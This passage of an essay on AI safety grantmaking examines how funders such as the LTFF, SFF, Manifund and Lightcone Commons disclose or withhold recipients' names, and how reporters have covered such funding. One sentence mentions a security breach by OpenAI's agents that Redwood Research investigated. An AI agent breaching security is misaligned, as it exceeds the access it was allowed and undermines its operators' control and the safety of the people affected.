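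In response to the complaint, Manifund's team explained what the announcement had left out: the anonymous donor had nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and the team had chosen those with $50,000, including some of its own members. The team wanted the people building the site to learn what making a grant was like, and had told the main donor in advance. The first commenter found this "a bit more palatable". Others were less convinced, and one argued that $10,000 would have been enough to test a website.

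The regrantor had to answer in public. They agreed that nobody would ordinarily hire them as a grantmaker, and said they had felt uncomfortable about the role and at first refused it. Another participant thought the average person would have found the criticism incredibly hurtful. A third participant rewrote it as a short, neutral question about how Manifund chose its regrantors, which covered the same inexperience and conflict. The funder could have answered that version just as well, so the criticism caused much unnecessary hurt. But a funder that publishes recipients' names cannot control how politely people discuss them.

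Some scrutiny was fair because the regrantor was giving money away, but the critic posted anonymously and left out the regrantor's name to make the discussion harder to find by search. Regrantors have since declared some conflicts. When two of them gave money to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, one added a conflict-of-interest note and the other mentioned working with Lightcone on new projects.

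### Reporters and the funding of policy staff

Journalists have traced AI safety money mainly to people close to government. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Bordelon used interviews, documents, Horizon's website and an Open Philanthropy web page. He also listed grants to think tanks, including one in 2020 for a researcher who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

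Ethics specialists told Bordelon that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the US Office of Congressional Ethics, thought it suggested an attempt to hide where the fellows' money came from, and called for full disclosure. Horizon replied that its fellowship did not pursue policy goals and that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence.

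"Covertly" is an odd word for a programme whose funder listed fellows by name on its website, though the money did pass through an intermediary, and Open Philanthropy would not tell Bordelon how much it had spent since the first grant of nearly $3 million. Publishing a grant therefore does not protect a recipient from accusations of secrecy. But an unreported grant to a congressional fellow would have looked far worse once a reporter found it, which is a strong argument for disclosure when the recipients are policy staff.

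Bordelon generally identified the congressional fellows by their offices rather than by name. In response, some offices played down the fellows' influence, and one senator's spokesperson said that the office's biosecurity fellow had only limited involvement in AI policy. That must have been unpleasant for the fellow, but it is much less serious than losing a job. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time.

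Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the same subject and counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Many had gone on to full-time government jobs, which the article presented as a sign of Horizon's lasting influence. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated page recommending Horizon to donors, reports that 100% of former fellows stayed in policy or public service. The figure comes from a supporter, and Horizon selects people who want such careers, but it counts against the idea that a publicly known grant of this kind ruins a career in government.

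Organisations have faced guilt by association. Another article from late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, noted that Open Philanthropy had given $1 million to The Argument, a news outlet, for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. It then listed headlines The Argument had published since, several of them critical of AI companies. The grant's stated purpose had nothing to do with AI, so the list implied a link without providing evidence that the money had influenced the coverage. Business reporters have mentioned grants more neutrally. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which had investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

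### Whether a published grant has cost anyone a job

Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a published AI safety grant cost its recipient a job or an appointment. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because employers rarely tell rejected applicants the real reason, and people who expected trouble could take a private grant or not apply.

The closest case concerns a past employer. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department replaced a former Anthropic researcher whom it had chosen to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes only one reason, that the department wanted to move in a different direction. According to NDTV, reports at the time suggested that the researcher was replaced for having worked at Anthropic, because the company was in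 a dispute with the Trump administration. If those reports are right, a link to an organisation in such a dispute can end a government appointment within days, and a published grant is also a link of this kind.

Effective altruism itself became a target that September. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, counted organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). These officials attacked the movement and its views on AI regulation, and neither article mentions anyone searching grant lists for names.

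A civil servant or an applicant for a federal post now has more reason to worry about a public grant from an effective altruism fund than in 2021, when the LTFF made its reports optional. The people the fund named in 2019, before it offered anonymity, are the most exposed. They could not have known how the government would see effective altruism seven years later, and other websites are still copying their entries.

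## The Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the new funds and platforms of 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers grant recipients little privacy, though Manifund has suggested it, among other funders, to people with sensitive projects. For every grant on its public list, the SFF names the round, the donor, the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives the payment and the purpose. The purpose is usually just "General support", but the donor column for 2026 shows how much Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were each to give to an organisation. Manifund, by contrast, let its largest early donor stay anonymous.

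The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can publish this much partly because it seldom funds people directly. Its 2026 rules required non-profit applicants to have charity status or a host charity, and companies to be incorporated. An independent researcher therefore needs a host before applying. Only two of the 115 entries for the 2026 main round give an individual's name, and they total $233,000, less than 0.4% of the money. The 2025 round had three such entries, worth $690,000. Most of the early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went to individuals, so the SFF's record is weak evidence that the LTFF could have named all its recipients.

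Having a host also gives some researchers a little privacy, probably by accident. One $100,000 entry from 2026 consists of two initials, the word "Research" and the name of the host charity. An employer searching for the researcher's name would not find this entry, but a donor can trace the money to a charity that publishes accounts. Other entries don't provide this privacy, such as one from 2020 that gives a person's full name, their university and the degree that $30,000 would help pay for.

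The SFF may show applications to its advisers, to evaluators and to other funders who might be interested, but it promises not to share them further without permission. It also asks applicants on its form how they want their information handled.

### Whether the SFF's list is complete

Oliver Habryka, the former LTFF manager, wrote in 2026 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had made all its grant recommendations public for more than six years. The SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), however, describes its table as containing "most" of the final recommendations. It gives two reasons, neither related to recipients' privacy: some grants might prove too difficult to arrange, and others might be added once their details were clearer.

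The amounts support Habryka's account. The 2024 entries add up to $19.01 million, the full amount the SFF recommended in that round. The SFF used the same wording in 2025, and those entries add up to the full $34.33 million. If any successful applicant in those rounds asked to stay off the list, the SFF must also have left their money out of its totals, and there is no sign that it did. The 2026 entries add up to about $63.1 million of an expected $63.64 million. Early payments that exceeded the final recommendation created similar gaps in 2024 and 2025, and probably explain this one.

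The one real gap in the list concerns those early payments, called Speculation Grants. The SFF makes them before its evaluators finish their work, and its 2024 and 2025 totals count them only for organisations that also won a final recommendation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the latest SFF round had more than 200 applications after the SFF removed those without an initial endorsement, which is normally a Speculation Grant. The list has 115 entries, so some 85 applicants may have received early money but no recommendation. At $20,000 each, a common amount in 2024, that would be $1.7 million, or less than 3% of the round.

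The list also shows only the first recipient of each grant, so a donor who insists on public grants can still pay for private ones by giving to another fund. In 2021 the SFF recommended two grants to the LTFF, totaling about $2.1 million, and correctly listed the LTFF as the recipient. The LTFF then passed the money on, partly to people it did not report. If it spent the later and larger grant, $1,417,000, the way it spent the rest of its money from January 2022 to April 2023, about $165,000 of Tallinn's money went to people on no public list.

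### Anonymous evaluators

The SFF gives its evaluators more privacy than its recipients. Six of the 12 evaluators agreed to be named in 2024, and nine of the 12 in 2025. The list also includes grants from an Initiative Committee but does not name its members. One of the committee's 2024 grants was $300,000 to the Center for AI Safety for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls. Another funder might not have disclosed a grant so close to government.

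Evaluators may publish their own assessments if they keep anonymous any colleague who asked for it and respect the applicants' privacy. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, published guides to non-profits in 2024 and 2025 that give some of the reasons the list leaves out. The SFF also marks a grant with an asterisk if an evaluator wants to disown it publicly, as it did for one grant in 2024 and two in 2025. The asterisk doesn't show who objected or why, so the organisation has no specific criticism to answer.

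An outsider who wants to detect favouritism needs to know both who received a grant and who recommended it. The LTFF named its managers but hid some recipients, and the SFF names recipients but hides some evaluators, so an outsider may lack one of the names at either fund. This matters less at the SFF because Tallinn is giving away his own money and presumably knows who the evaluators are, since he has to decide how far to rely on each of them. The LTFF's small donors did not know who the unnamed recipients were.

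### The LTFF closes and the Transformative AI Fund opens

In August 2026 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. They explained that other funders had since set up large AI safety programmes and that they had other work they valued more. Some of the grants they most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, were also legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism. They did not give the dispute over private grants as a reason.

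The managers planned to give three-quarters of the roughly $3.7 million left to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons. The rest would go to the LTFF's successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. The new fund supports much the same people as the LTFF did. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, it makes grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals and new organisations.

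EA Funds describes the new fund as "transparent by default". Its rule differs from the LTFF's 2021 opt-out on nearly every point:

| | LTFF, from November 2021 | Transformative AI Fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal treatment | Public report optional | Entry in the public grants database |
| Who decides on privacy | The recipient | The fund, "in collaboration with the grantee" |
| Reason needed | None | The work "should not be publicized" |
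| Effect on the chance of a grant | Very rare for individuals and new organisations | Not stated |
| Entry without a name | Available | Not mentioned |
| Private grants that worry the managers | Possible referral to another funder | Not mentioned |
| What the public learns about unlisted grants | Their number and total, in occasional reports | Their inclusion in breakdowns by cause area and size, at first every quarter |

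The most important change is that recipients can no longer opt out of being named just by asking. Linch Zhang suspected in 2024 that some people requested anonymity only because having a grant made public can be annoying, and the new fund can refuse such requests. EA Funds does not explain what happens if the fund and a recipient disagree, but presumably the recipient must accept the listing or turn down the money.

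The new rule also refers to the work, whereas Asya Bergal's reasons for the 2021 opt-out were about the person. Read strictly, the rule gives no protection to someone who needs a few months' living costs and fears a hostile employer if their research isn't sensitive. The fund may well be more generous in practice, but applicants cannot know that in advance, and Bergal was worried about people who never applied.

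If EA Funds intends to stop listing grants anonymously, that would be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues counted 25 LTFF recipients who asked for an anonymised entry between May 2023 and March 2024, and only 13 who asked for no report. Without the anonymous option, a grant to someone with a good case for privacy would be left out of the database, and donors would not see its amount or purpose either.

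The breakdowns help donors, and they resemble the totals by type of grant that a reader suggested in 2021. But they could reveal more than the fund intends, because anyone can subtract the grants in the public database from the totals in the report. The fund began with about $1 million, enough for about 24 grants of the LTFF's average size. If it left 9% of them out of the database, as the LTFF did in 2023 and 2024, there would be about two private grants. Subtraction could then reveal their cause areas and approximate amounts, and a colleague might guess who received them. The fund could avoid this by using broader categories, or by waiting until it had enough private grants to report together.

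EA Funds promised the first quarterly report before the end of 2026 and asked readers to judge the fund by its reports, not by the launch announcement. Quarterly reporting is a demanding schedule compared with the LTFF's last two reports, which covered 16 and 11 months. On the fund's page, the section on why someone might not want to donate mentions only doubts about the importance of AI. Donors complained in 2022 that EA Funds did not warn them about unreported grants in this kind of section, and the new page still has no such warning.

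### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in 2026 to open the S-Process to more donors. Donors can follow the recommendations of evaluators they choose, pick projects directly, or do both. Those who want to fund the same project split the cost. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF, several anonymous donors and others.

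Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, shows participating funders every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money. In 2023 he had complained that donors to a fund like the LTFF had little insight into its grants. Evaluators decide who can read each evaluation, and Habryka encourages them to share with all the funders and evaluators on the platform. He expects them to choose narrower audiences if the number of funders grows so large that privacy becomes a problem.

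Only fairly wealthy donors can see the applications. Habryka looks for a substantial chance that a funder will give at least $50,000 in the coming round, while Mowshowitz invites anyone giving away more than $100,000 in the year. Mowshowitz says the only restriction is that funders must be trusted to keep the necessary confidences. Someone who gave $500 to the LTFF therefore cannot see the applications, even though their money may be in the round. The LTFF's managers see them on the donor's behalf.

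#### What applicants cannot control

According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page, funders can make their own grants public. Evaluators can publish the order in which they would fund projects, including each project's name and how much of the recommended money it received. The page does not offer recipients a veto. Funders and evaluators therefore decide what the public sees, whereas the LTFF's opt-out left that decision to the recipient.

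A grant is less likely to stay private when several funders split its cost, because any one participant can reveal it. If *n* funders and evaluators are free to publish the grant, and each does so independently with probability *p*, the chance that it stays private is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four participants and a 30% chance for each, that is 24%. This figure is only an illustration, because real participants influence one another, but a recipient who wants privacy would still need all of them to agree not to publish.

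Unsuccessful applicants also risk being named. On Lightcone Commons, funders, evaluators and direct grantors, who have budgets for immediate grants, may consult outsiders about an application and may publicly reveal that someone applied. Applicants there can't know in advance whether this will happen, whereas Manifund applicants know from the start that their requests are public. An applicant can leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to request it after agreeing on confidentiality. This would protect a medical history or a hazardous research method, but not the fact that the person had asked for money.

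The LTFF passed almost all of its applications to the platform when it had permission, and said that the applicants should have been notified. But those applicants had agreed only to let other funders see their applications, not to let those funders publish their names. An applicant relying on the LTFF's opt-out may not have noticed the difference. Lightcone Commons could solve this fairly easily by asking every applicant whether they may be publicly named and showing funders the answer beside the application.

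By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round and published a report on its website about what it had funded. Its rules for applicants, however, leave individual disclosures to the funders and evaluators.

Publishing recipients' names would help with conflicts of interest, which the platform's own precautions only partly address. Because Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the head of the platform, Lightcone waived its 3% platform fee and the evaluators' 2% fee on the LTFF's money. A commenter on the closing announcement approved but thought the larger problem was bias, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. Other funders in the round see the names and can look for such connections, but the public can do so only for grants that somebody publishes.

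### Reporting to donors instead of the public

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, goes further in this direction with a private fund that reports to its donors but not to the public. The site grantmaking.ai, which also opened in 2026, makes most of each application public but lets applicants keep some details private. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, so a project may have a public page on one site and a confidential evaluation on the other.

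Private reports can serve donors better than public ones. An evaluator can tell 20 funders that a project's leader seems unreliable, but publishing that would be cruel, and the evaluator might be afraid to do it. The LTFF published such doubts in 2019, while Manifund's regrantors mostly leave them out. A confidential report can include them without revealing them to every future employer of the recipient.

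Withholding the names disadvantages everyone outside the group. Other funders cannot see which projects already have money, and a former colleague who knows that a recipient is dishonest does not hear about the grant and so cannot warn anyone. A researcher who wanted to follow up on past grants, as Nuño Sempere did for the LTFF, would need the fund's permission, and a fund with poor results has little reason to give it.

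Private reporting also works only if a fund has few donors or chooses them carefully. Longview and Lightcone Commons can report privately because they work with people who give large sums. A fund that accepts $10 from anyone cannot, because a journalist or a curious employer could donate $10 and read the report. The LTFF could have shown its private grants to a few large donors, as one of its managers suggested in 2023, but showing them to all its donors would in effect have made them public.
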